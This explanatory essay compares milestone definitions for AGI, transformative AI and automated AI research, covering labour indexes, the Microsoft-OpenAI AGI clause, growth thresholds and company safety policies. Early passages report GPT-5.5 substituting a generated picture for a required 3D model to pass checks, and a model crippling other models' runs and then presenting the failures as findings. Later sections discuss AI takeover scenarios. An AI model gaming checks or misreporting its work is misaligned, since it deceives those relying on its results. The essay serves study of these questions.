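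When the index came out in 2025, the best AI system completed 2.5% of projects to this standard. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some of this rise probably comes from the testers giving the newer models more time, larger budgets and a second AI to criticise their drafts.

The index also shows that an AI can pass off shortcuts as finished work unless somebody checks the work properly. For one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce a realistic picture of it. Its 3D model was crude, so it made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas human evaluators passed 6.3%.

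Even this test leaves out a lot of work, because it excludes projects that require dealing directly with a client. The research group Epoch AI got closer to an ordinary job by testing AI on its own staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*) graded the results by the standards they apply to employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI.

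The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. This doesn't mean they could do 65% of the job, because Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back all of the work if a colleague had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, Astra capped other models' output so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the two newest models also fell short of the employee standard, although they led Epoch's index of general capability.

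Eleven tasks from one research group can't represent the whole economy. The scores may also understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the test once Fable 5.1 could usually do it. Epoch now partly automates that step.

### When AGI was a contract term

OpenAI's definition once had legal force. In 2019 Microsoft invested in OpenAI and got commercial rights to its technology that would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) quotes the contract's definition, which matches the charter's except that it says "a highly autonomous system" instead of "systems". That change would exclude a collection of specialised programs, but it leaves the other questions open.

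OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune. The worry was reasonable because a declaration could free OpenAI from its obligations, and the definition was loose enough to support an early one.

A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from a report by The Information, which was based on documents that OpenAI gave to investors. The companies' announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 don't mention the figure.

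A company's profits are easier to check than whether its AI outperforms people at most work. But profits also depend on costs and competitors, and a popular enough product could earn $100 billion without being general. The reported test required only the ability to earn the money, so before the money came in, the companies could still have argued about whether the test had been met.

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. A lot of money depended on the panel's decision:

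- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 either way, and would include models built after AGI.

The panel meant that OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement did not name any panel members or give the standard they would apply. Two months earlier Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term", as The Decoder pointed out. In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft confirmed in a joint statement that the definition and the process were unchanged.

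On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the terms again. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) both published, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in force, and Quartz (2026) explained that Microsoft no longer has to assess whether OpenAI has reached AGI to know how much OpenAI owes it.

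Both companies had good lawyers and access to the technology, and they chose fixed dates over a judgement about AGI. This suggests that appointing a neutral judge isn't enough if nobody has agreed what the judge should look for. Forecasters have the same problem when they leave a question about AGI to a panel. The companies' choice doesn't prove that such a judgement is impossible, since there is no public record of the panel ever ruling, and they also had commercial reasons to renegotiate, such as letting OpenAI sell its products through other cloud providers.

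Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, but the remark did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft. A year earlier, OpenAI could have used a formal declaration of AGI to challenge Microsoft's rights.

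## Transformative AI: milestones defined by effects on the world

Microsoft and OpenAI cared about the date of AGI because money depended on it. Most other people who ask for a date want to know when their work, their government or their safety might change. Forecasts of transformative AI estimate the timing of those changes directly. Few people would need to prepare for a model that got full marks on every cognitive test but left ordinary life unchanged. Hardly anyone would care that a model had no hearing and a poor memory if it helped scientists cure most cancers in five years.

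A definition based on effects, like one based on paid work, needs no theory of intelligence. A company can train a model on the kind of puzzles that appear in a test, but it can't train one to fake a transformation of the world.

### Karnofsky's two definitions

The short definition that Karnofsky gave in 2016, a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution, leaves a lot of room for judgement, as he admitted. He therefore added a longer one, which AI can meet in any of three ways:

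- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that later becomes the main driver of such a transition.
- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of world wages, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the technology that drives the transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

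Karnofsky fixed the jobs and wages at their 2016 levels, which avoids an ambiguity in OpenAI's charter over whether "work" means current or future jobs. But the jobs condition describes what AI *can* do, so a system could meet it before anyone outside the laboratory had used it. Karnofsky thought AI that met the longer definition would quite likely meet the short one too, though neither strictly implies the other.

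The choice between the short and longer definitions can change the order of the milestones. Karnofsky considered high-level machine intelligence, meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, to be mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI. He could therefore use a survey about high-level machine intelligence to support his view that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That reasoning works well under the longer definition. Under the short one, machines that could do most jobs might exist for years before any great transition, in which case transformative AI would come after AGI.

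Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) describes a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", or PASTA, meaning AI that can automate all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a single system or many. For example, some AIs might write papers, others might check them for errors, and "manager" AIs might divide up the work.

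The word "all" matters because the number of people limits the pace of research as long as people have to do some of the steps. That is true today, even though computers help scientists a great deal, and it would still be true if AI did 95% of the work. If AI could do every step, including finding cheaper ways to make more AI, new ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would have more new ideas.

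Karnofsky used the idea of PASTA partly to avoid the "unnecessary baggage" of debates about AGI. PASTA is much broader than automated AI research because it also covers fields like medicine and energy. It is a capability, but Karnofsky cares about it because of the effects he predicts it would have.

### Grades of transformation

The word "transformative" is confusing because people also use it for much smaller changes than this milestone describes. In 2018 the White House said that AI was already transforming American life and business. Open Philanthropy published a note explaining that it meant something far larger than what people usually mean by a "4th industrial revolution".

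Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, compared four definitions of transformative AI and found all of them ambiguous. One described AI that can "go beyond a narrow task" but falls short of superintelligence. This definition doesn't mention effects on the world, and an ordinary chatbot would probably meet it.

They proposed three grades instead. Every grade requires *practically irreversible* change, which no motivated group could undo with the knowledge and resources it had. Electricity is an example, because getting rid of it now would disrupt hospitals and trade so badly that many people would die. The grades differ in how many parts of life change and how extreme the changes are.

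| Grade | What changes | Historical comparison | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Mainly one area, such as war or education | Nuclear weapons' effect on warfare | Mass surveillance or drone swarms |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | AI that makes decisions across many industries |
| Radically transformative | Most aspects of life, enough to radically change measures of progress and well-being | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | Systems that together can do most economically relevant tasks |

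Karnofsky's transformative AI is the highest of these grades. A forecast of "transformative AI by 2035" could therefore mean an effect like electricity's to one reader and one like the Industrial Revolution's to another. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their day could reach the lowest grade without further technical progress if governments used it widely enough for surveillance or weapons.

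The lower grades may not give warning of the higher ones. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone caution that AI might skip the lower grades, since a sudden advance could have radical effects with no smaller ones beforehand. A lower grade also may not lead to a higher one. Nuclear weapons, for example, transformed warfare without leading directly to any broader transformation.

All three grades refer to AI's *potential* to cause change, because nobody can be sure in advance what a system will do to society. Forecasters can therefore apply the grades early, but they lose some of the advantage of defining a milestone by its effects, because until an economy has visibly changed, people can only argue about whether a system could change it.

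### Growth as a threshold

One way to quantify transformative AI is by its effect on economic growth. *Gross world product*, the total output of the world economy, has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, according to Open Philanthropy. For her 2020 forecast, Cotra set the threshold at AI systems "capable of causing" a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, as she explains in Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives Cotra's threshold as growth of roughly 20–30% a year and calls anything above 30% *explosive growth*.

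Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed a lower threshold in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says self-claiming AGI is "nonsensical benchmark hacking"*, Nadella dismissed companies' own announcements of AGI and noted that developed countries were growing by only about 2% a year. He suggested 10% growth as the test, which METR lists among the definitions of AGI based on economic effects. At the time, Microsoft could lose valuable rights if OpenAI declared AGI, so a demanding standard also suited its interests.

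If an economy grows by a fraction g each year, the time it takes to double is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10% growth, for example, this is 0.693 / 0.0953, or about 7.3 years.

| Annual growth | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23.4 | 1.3 times | 2.1 times |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 times | 10.8 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | 706 times |

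At 30% growth, the economy would become ten times larger in under nine years, which would take 78 years at 3%.

A tenfold acceleration fits Karnofsky's comparison with the Industrial Revolution quite well. In the historical data that Davidson uses, growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The rise from 0.3% to 3% spans the Industrial Revolution, so a rise from 3% to 30% would be a proportionally similar change. The estimates for early centuries are much less reliable than recent figures. Nadella's 10% would be only about a threefold acceleration, though still extraordinary for the whole world.

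A numerical growth threshold needs careful wording, because a recovery from disaster could meet it. Suppose a disaster cut world output from 100 to 70 and output recovered to 95 the next year. Growth that year would be 36%, which is explosive by Davidson's threshold, though the world would be poorer than before the disaster. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) rules this out by requiring a year's output to exceed 130% of the highest level in any earlier year, so the recovering economy would have to exceed 130.

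Unlike the other thresholds, Cotra's 2020 version assumes that people use the AI "everywhere that it would be economically profitable to use it". AI could therefore meet her definition while the world economy was still growing by 3%, if firms were slow to adopt it. A statistician could check Nadella's or Davidson's threshold against published figures, but checking Cotra's would require estimating how fast the economy would grow if every firm that could profit from the AI used it.

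### When growth figures come too late

Some decisions have to be made before economic growth speeds up. In *The date of AI Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that people trying to reduce the risks of AI should plan around the *point of no return*, when they can no longer reduce those risks significantly. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he gave several reasons why this point might come years before AI has much effect on world output.

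Faster economic growth would result from AI's capabilities, but it could take a while. Firms would have to design new products and robots, test them, build factories, and compete with established rivals. Gaining political or military power might take less time and need fewer copies of the AI. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run would be far too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might pay that for a brilliant strategist. Governments might also keep their best AI for their own use, so it would add little to output.

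Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still following its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Someone relying on growth figures would have recognized the importance of Europe's technological advantage far too late. Kokotajlo accepts that the comparison is imperfect and that his arguments aren't conclusive. He thinks the point of no return could also coincide with faster growth or come years after it.

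The objection is most serious for people worried about losing control of AI. It matters less to a finance ministry planning its tax revenue, because economic growth is close to what the ministry wants to forecast.

Capability tests would usually give earlier warning, but they miss things too. A change in the test setup can move a model's score by tens of points, as ARC-AGI-3 showed. Sarma and colleagues warn that the broad, real-world capabilities of greatest concern may be hard to verify in a laboratory. Some of Kokotajlo's own scenarios involve AI that would fail any test of AGI, such as persuasion tools that damage public debate until people can no longer agree on how to govern AI. Output figures would also miss that damage, but they do include the effects of AI uses that no tester thought of, if those uses affect what people buy and sell.

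Kokotajlo thinks it is better to struggle to define the right thing precisely than to define the wrong thing easily. That is a good rule for deciding what to prepare for, but it works less well for choosing a forecasting question, because people might not recognise the point of no return even after passing it, and then nobody could grade the forecasts.

### AI that could carry on without people

Writing in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, Cotra proposed *self-sufficient AI* as a milestone that depends on both capability and deployment. The term means a population of AI systems, together with its supporting machines and industries, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

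To stay switched on, the AIs would need robots to run and repair power stations, the grid and the buildings that house their chips. At first, they could increase their numbers by improving their software so that more copies fitted on the same hardware. Eventually they would need new hardware, which would mean mining very pure quartz, making it into silicon wafers, etching chips onto the wafers, and building more data centres and power stations. Over longer periods they would have to find substitutes for scarce materials, cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

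AI therefore reaches this milestone only when its weakest necessary ability is good enough. A data centre full of brilliant AI researchers would still lose power if no robot could replace a burnt-out electrical transformer. When Cotra wrote, she thought AI clearly lacked the necessary abilities but would more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years.

An AI could also have every ability it needs to be self-sufficient and still not be, because people still ran the power stations. Cotra calls this dependence on deployment "a feature rather than a bug". She expects AI companies, chip factories and their suppliers to automate their work as soon as they can, because this would make production faster and cheaper. She thinks regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks might delay them by a couple of years at most, since the industry likes new technology and is not heavily regulated. AI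 companies could also take over the parts of the supply chain that were slow to change.

Somebody who expects a delay of twenty years therefore disagrees with Cotra about the future, and the milestone makes that disagreement clear. People can easily interpret "virtually all cognitive tasks" differently, but the claim that machines would carry on for centuries if a plague killed everyone in 2036 is concrete and hard to misunderstand. Cotra suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that claim crazy.

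Self-sufficiency also matters to the question of human extinction, because AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would soon shut down too. But Cotra accepts that AI might take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so this milestone only partly answers Kokotajlo's objection, and safety measures can't wait for it.

Nobody can run the obvious test of removing all the humans. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the research, robots are common, and it isn't clear whether the few people still working in the supply chain are replaceable. Observers could perhaps check one part of the supply chain at a time, such as whether a chip factory could run for months with nobody inside. This would still miss occasional help by phone from an engineer elsewhere.

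In a later Planned Obsolescence post, Cotra broke the physical side of the problem into stages. *AI production* covers chips, chip factories, the firms that equip them, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI. She applies three thresholds to it, which she also applies to AI research:

- **Adequacy:** AI and machines could keep some production going without people.
- **Parity:** losing the AI would reduce production more than losing the people.
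- **Supremacy:** removing the people would increase production.

In the made-up figures below, people and AI working together always produce 100 units.

| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 80 |
| Adequacy | 2 | 60 |
| Parity | 40 | 35 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 10 |

The losses from removing people and removing AI needn't add up to 100%, because each makes the other more productive. For example, Cotra thinks farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up all their machines. They would fall by 100% if the farmers disappeared, so farm machinery hasn't reached adequacy.

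Adequacy in AI production is close to bare self-sufficiency. Cotra expects that by the time AI reaches supremacy, a much higher threshold, people would be worse than useless at almost any physical task with a measurable result, every country would depend on a fully automated military, and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to. Supremacy would be an even later warning than many growth thresholds. The economists Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise growth.

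### Very capable AI with slow adoption

Even if AI could do most jobs, using robots where necessary, for no more than it costs to employ people, laws, habits and caution could stop most firms from using it. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander calls this kind of delay the *diffusion gap*. He defines it as the time between when AI could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and when it actually does half of them, and gives it a 50% chance of lasting less than ten years.

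During the gap, some milestones would have been reached and others would not. Whether some had been reached would depend on whether the AI industry was as slow to automate as other industries.

| Milestone | Adoption slow everywhere | Adoption slow outside the AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's short definition | Not yet | Not yet |
| Karnofsky's jobs condition | Met | Met |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's top grade | Probably met, since potential counts | Probably met, since potential counts |
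| Cotra's 2020 threshold | Met if full use would speed up growth tenfold | Met if full use would speed up growth tenfold |
| Nadella's 10% growth | Not met | Not met at first |
| Davidson's 30% growth | Not met | Not met at first |
| Self-sufficient AI | Not met | Met once the whole supply chain can run without people |

If adoption were slow everywhere, AI could meet Karnofsky's longer definition of transformative AI without having transformed anything. It would not yet meet the definition of self-sufficient AI, because people would still be running the mines and power stations.

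If only the AI industry automated quickly, world growth could stay modest for years. Suppose the industry began at 2% of the world economy and doubled every year, while everything else grew by 3%. World growth would be only 4.9% in the first year. It would pass Nadella's 10% in the fourth year and Davidson's 30% in the sixth, and by then the AI industry would make up more than half of the world economy.

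## Automated AI research as the milestone to forecast

Growth figures might reveal transformative AI too late to be a useful warning, and people can't agree on a test for AGI. Many forecasters therefore prefer to ask when AI will be able to do AI research, because that could happen before the other two milestones and make both arrive sooner.

Skill at AI research, unlike skill at tax law, affects how good AI becomes at everything else. If AI excelled at AI research, next year's models might be better at chemistry, tax law and AI research itself. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years, so people would face many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, such as what to do about new weapons.

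In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra estimates that once AI matters more to AI research than people do, AI companies will in effect have millions of researchers instead of thousands. She expects these researchers to produce AI that can learn new skills, including operating robots and mining, from far less data than today's systems need. If she is right, AGI forecasts that extend current trends will probably give too late a date.

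AI might also learn to do AI research before it can do most other jobs, partly because the work doesn't require a robot or a professional licence. Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* that much of AI research is software engineering, and that researchers spend most of their time looking for small gains in efficiency. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly says that ideas that change the whole field arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again.

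One objection is that choosing what to work on matters most. Ball accepts that AI often fails to propose interesting hypotheses, and that deciding which ideas get computing power involves a lot of persuasion and office politics. Anthropic argues that research would still speed up greatly if people only set the direction and AI did everything else. That is a good reason to care about partial automation, but it makes the milestone harder to define. Ball doubts that automation will happen as "one recognizably discrete event", and expects most of it to happen out of public view.

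### What AI researchers expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described much the same route to it, in which AI first speeds up programming, then handles parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research projects alone. One company researcher thought a model that was very good at coding would already be almost good enough at AI research. The participants disagreed about what would happen after automation, and the academics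 were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers.

Seventeen participants also expected that companies or governments would increasingly keep AI with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. The most common reason, raised in 12 interviews, was that releasing such a model would help competitors. But when Field and colleagues sorted the 20 clearest answers about release, only 10 plainly expected companies to keep these models internal. Four expected public release, often because companies need revenue and investment, and six gave mixed answers.

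These numbers don't measure what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about six in seven didn't take part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through recommendations and contacts from an AI safety training programme. People who take the idea seriously were probably more likely to agree to an interview.

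The answers also depended on a loose definition. Field and colleagues asked about "AI Systems for AI R&D Automation" (ASARA), which they defined for participants as systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models. Today's coding agents almost certainly meet that definition. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes two much stricter ones. Eth and Davidson, who coined the term, meant AI that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Davidson and Houlden meant AI that could replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, which would give a company with 1,000 researchers the equivalent of 900,000.

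### What "recursive self-improvement" means

*Recursive self-improvement* is a common name for AI improving AI, and its meaning varies even more. Two METR researchers explain in a note for the group that everyone uses the term for feedback from AI's abilities to the improvement of AI, but that people disagree about how strong the feedback must be. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy apply it to any feedback. Others require growth to be faster than exponential, so that each doubling of ability takes less time than the one before. Anthropic requires the AI to be fully autonomous.

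Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on the definition. Under the loosest one, it began when programmers first used AI to help them build AI. Anthropic, using its own definition, wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". To avoid this confusion, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether feedback is strong enough to produce a self-sustaining acceleration. Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't strong enough yet, but is getting stronger.

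In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen argues that even fully automated AI research doesn't fit the original meaning of "recursive self-improvement". In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used the term for an AI that rewrites the program it is running on. An AI that trains a separate, better model hasn't improved itself in that sense.

### Removing the people or the AI

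Cotra counts AI research as fully automated if dismissing all the technical staff at the leading AI company would slow its progress on relevant benchmarks by less than 25%. She calls this figure "pretty arbitrary" and notes that changing it would make the milestone easier or harder to reach.

She also applies her three thresholds for AI production (adequacy, parity and supremacy) to AI research. AI has already reached supremacy in chess, because a human partner can now only make a chess program play worse.

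Suppose an AI company makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make only 20 without its people and 60 without its AI. The company has reached adequacy because its AI could make some progress alone, but it hasn't reached parity because losing the people would reduce progress more than losing the AI.

The two losses add up to 120% because some of the progress needs both people and AI. People could make 60 units alone and the AI could make 20 alone. The other 20 need both, as when a researcher thinks of a question and the AI runs fifty experiments overnight to answer it. The company would lose those 20 units whether it lost the people or the AI, so they count towards both losses.

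The losses can also add up to less than 100%. If a company had too few chips to test all its ideas, either its people or its AI alone might keep all the chips in use. Removing the people might then reduce progress by 15%, and removing the AI by only 10%. This company would pass Cotra's 25% test without having reached parity. Cotra thinks of the test as somewhat beyond parity, but passing it guarantees parity only if the two losses add up to at least 50%.

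A removal test measures whether AI can do AI research without people, which is what many forecasters want to know, but no company is likely to run one because it would have to hand its research over to AI. In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research would probably stop within weeks without people, though she also said she wouldn't be totally shocked to learn that AI had already reached adequacy. Huge numbers of AI agents writing terrible code might still make a little progress over several years.

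The result could also depend on how long the test lasted. AI might do well for a month by finishing experiments that people had planned, then run out of good ideas.

### Ladders from coding to research

The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" milestone applies Cotra's removal test for parity to programming alone. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo writes that the milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The name is a little misleading, because human engineers could still be better than AI at many tasks.

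The group's 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, used a stricter milestone called the "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. An AI that wrote nearly all of a company's code but failed at the hardest parts could qualify as an automated coder but not as a superhuman coder.

Next comes the "superhuman AI researcher", which *AI 2027* defined as an AI that matched the best human AI researcher, worked faster and cost little enough for a company to run many copies. According to Cunningham, the group later specified that the AI must work 30 times as fast, with 30 times as many agents. It must also have varied enough expertise to meet that standard, on average, against other top researchers with complementary skills.

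*AI 2027* also describes a "superintelligent AI researcher", whose lead over the superhuman one is twice the superhuman one's lead over an automated version of a company's median researcher. Checking this would require a scale of research ability, and no agreed scale exists.

A ladder like this lets forecasters disagree about a particular step. Two people might both expect an automated coder soon, but one might think AI will take another ten years to develop *research taste*, the skill of choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing.

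Ryan Greenblatt defines his levels by how much AI accelerates research labour, rather than by which jobs it can do. If 100 researchers with AI do as much work as 300 would without it, AI has tripled their labour but probably not their progress, because experiments also need chips and time to run. Ball thinks automated research might double the yearly gains in the efficiency of AI algorithms, or might raise them by only 20%. Forecasters who predict "a threefold acceleration" should therefore specify whether they mean labour or progress.

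### What OpenAI and Anthropic are aiming for

On 28 October 2025, the same day that OpenAI said a panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, Altman discussed two narrower company targets in a livestream: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (Harvey, 2025) described the researcher as fully automated and able to handle entire projects by itself.

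OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the intern target. It defined a research intern as AI that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher days.

The qualifiers make this much easier to achieve than automated research. "Well-defined" leaves out deciding what to investigate, and "under human direction" allows people to step in when the AI gets stuck. The definition also gives no success rate. OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The name is fair because human interns need help too, but someone who had forecast the date of an "automated research intern" could reasonably have expected more independence.

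OpenAI now describes its 2028 target as an automated AI researcher that can work "under human supervision". It wants this system to advance deep learning, the main method behind today's AI, and *alignment*, the effort to get AI to act as people intend. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, takes the target to mean a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. "Supervision" could range from approving every experiment to reading a monthly summary.

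OpenAI may want people to supervise AI research even if the AI could do it without them. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that the main challenge was to automate AI research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". A company that did this might never run research without people, however good its AI became. Forecasters who use this milestone should therefore say whether it requires AI research to happen without people or only requires AI to be capable of it.

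Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic gives no target date and says this outcome isn't inevitable. Jack Clark, who co-wrote *When AI builds itself*, has called this definition the "maximalist" version. His "prosaic" version is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies, which Anthropic thinks is the more likely path on present evidence. Anthropic expects that even this speed-up could let a company of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or more, though it would not meet the maximalist definition.

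In another way, Anthropic's definition is loose, because it doesn't specify how good the successor must be or how long the AI may take to build it. The AI in the earlier example makes 20 units of progress a year alone, while the whole company makes 100, so it might be able to design its own successor if it had five times as long as the company would need.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) uses a different criterion for recursive self-improvement. Each system must help build a successor that is better at making improvements, so that the next step of similar size takes less work, or the same resources produce a bigger step. These gains must also continue from one system to the next. People can help at every step, so a company could meet this criterion with all its staff still at work. An AI that built one slightly better successor by itself and then got stuck would meet only Anthropic's criterion.

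### Thresholds in safety policies

AI companies also have safety policies that call for stronger precautions once AI reaches certain levels of research ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for automated research in fields such as energy, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, because AI is probably good at it, it is easier to assess, and faster progress there could quickly bring on the other dangers. AI crosses the threshold in either of two ways:

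- Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress becomes at least twice as fast, plausibly in large part because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the speed of progress means making two years' progress in one. Suppose more computing power and better algorithms together normally had the same effect as multiplying computing power by 9 each year. At double the speed, a year's progress would have the same effect as multiplying computing power by 81 (9 × 9) rather than 18. Anthropic compares the new speed with the speed it would otherwise expect, and with the fastest speed it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research.

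Anthropic has revised this threshold repeatedly, and its July 2026 revision covers the case where automated research only offsets a slowdown. If a chip shortage halved the speed of AI progress and automated research doubled it again, progress would look steady, even though losing the AI would cut it in half. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't cross the threshold, because the slowdown might keep cancelling out the speed-up. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Cotra's approach of removing the AI would show how much the company now relied on it, which can't be seen from the overall speed of progress.

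OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher an excellent mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" in either of two ways:

- It is a "superhuman research-scientist agent".
- It produces an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 in a fifth of the time this would have taken in 2024, and keeps up that speed for several months.

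OpenAI's policy at the Critical level is to halt further development until it has specified good enough safeguards. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI hasn't explained what would make a research scientist "superhuman" and that OpenAI itself decides whether a model qualifies. Before OpenAI released its safety report on GPT-5.5, outside evaluators tested the model's biological and cybersecurity abilities but not its ability to improve AI.

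The speed test is more precise, but its result could come too late, and OpenAI rightly calls it a lagging indicator. Three months at five times the 2024 speed would produce 15 months' worth of progress at the 2024 rate before OpenAI could be sure that the speed-up had lasted.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra precautions. The April 2026 version combines AI research ability and misalignment (AI pursuing aims its developers didn't intend) into one area of risk. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the update an improvement but criticises it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

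To see how far these definitions differ, suppose the example company's AI later gets much better. The company now makes 300 units of progress a year. It would make 100 without its people and 60 without its AI, which is also the speed it reached before it had AI to help.

| Milestone | Company making 100 units | Company making 300 units |
|---|---|---|
| Any feedback from AI to AI progress | Reached | Reached |
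| Cotra's adequacy | Reached | Reached |
| AI that can build its successor alone (Anthropic) | Perhaps | Probably |
| Cotra's parity | Not reached | Reached |
| Progress twice as fast (Anthropic's policy) | Not reached | Reached if further acceleration is likely |
| Progress five times as fast (OpenAI's Critical level) | Not reached | Reached if it lasts several months |
| Cotra's full automation | Not reached | Not reached |

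At 300 units, AI has made progress five times as fast, but progress would still fall by two-thirds if the company dismissed the people. The company could therefore have to halt development under OpenAI's policy while its research was still far from fully automated by Cotra's definition.

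## The view that AGI is no longer a usable milestone

All three milestones have competing definitions, but AGI is the one some researchers want to abandon. Some of them think the term was useful until AI progress made its vagueness a problem, while others think it never marked an important moment.

### A vague destination seen up close

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. People disagree about whether it means matching humans or exceeding them, and whether it covers every task or only most cognitive ones. This vagueness did little harm in the early 2000s, because all AI was narrow and "AGI" was a clear enough name for something far more capable.

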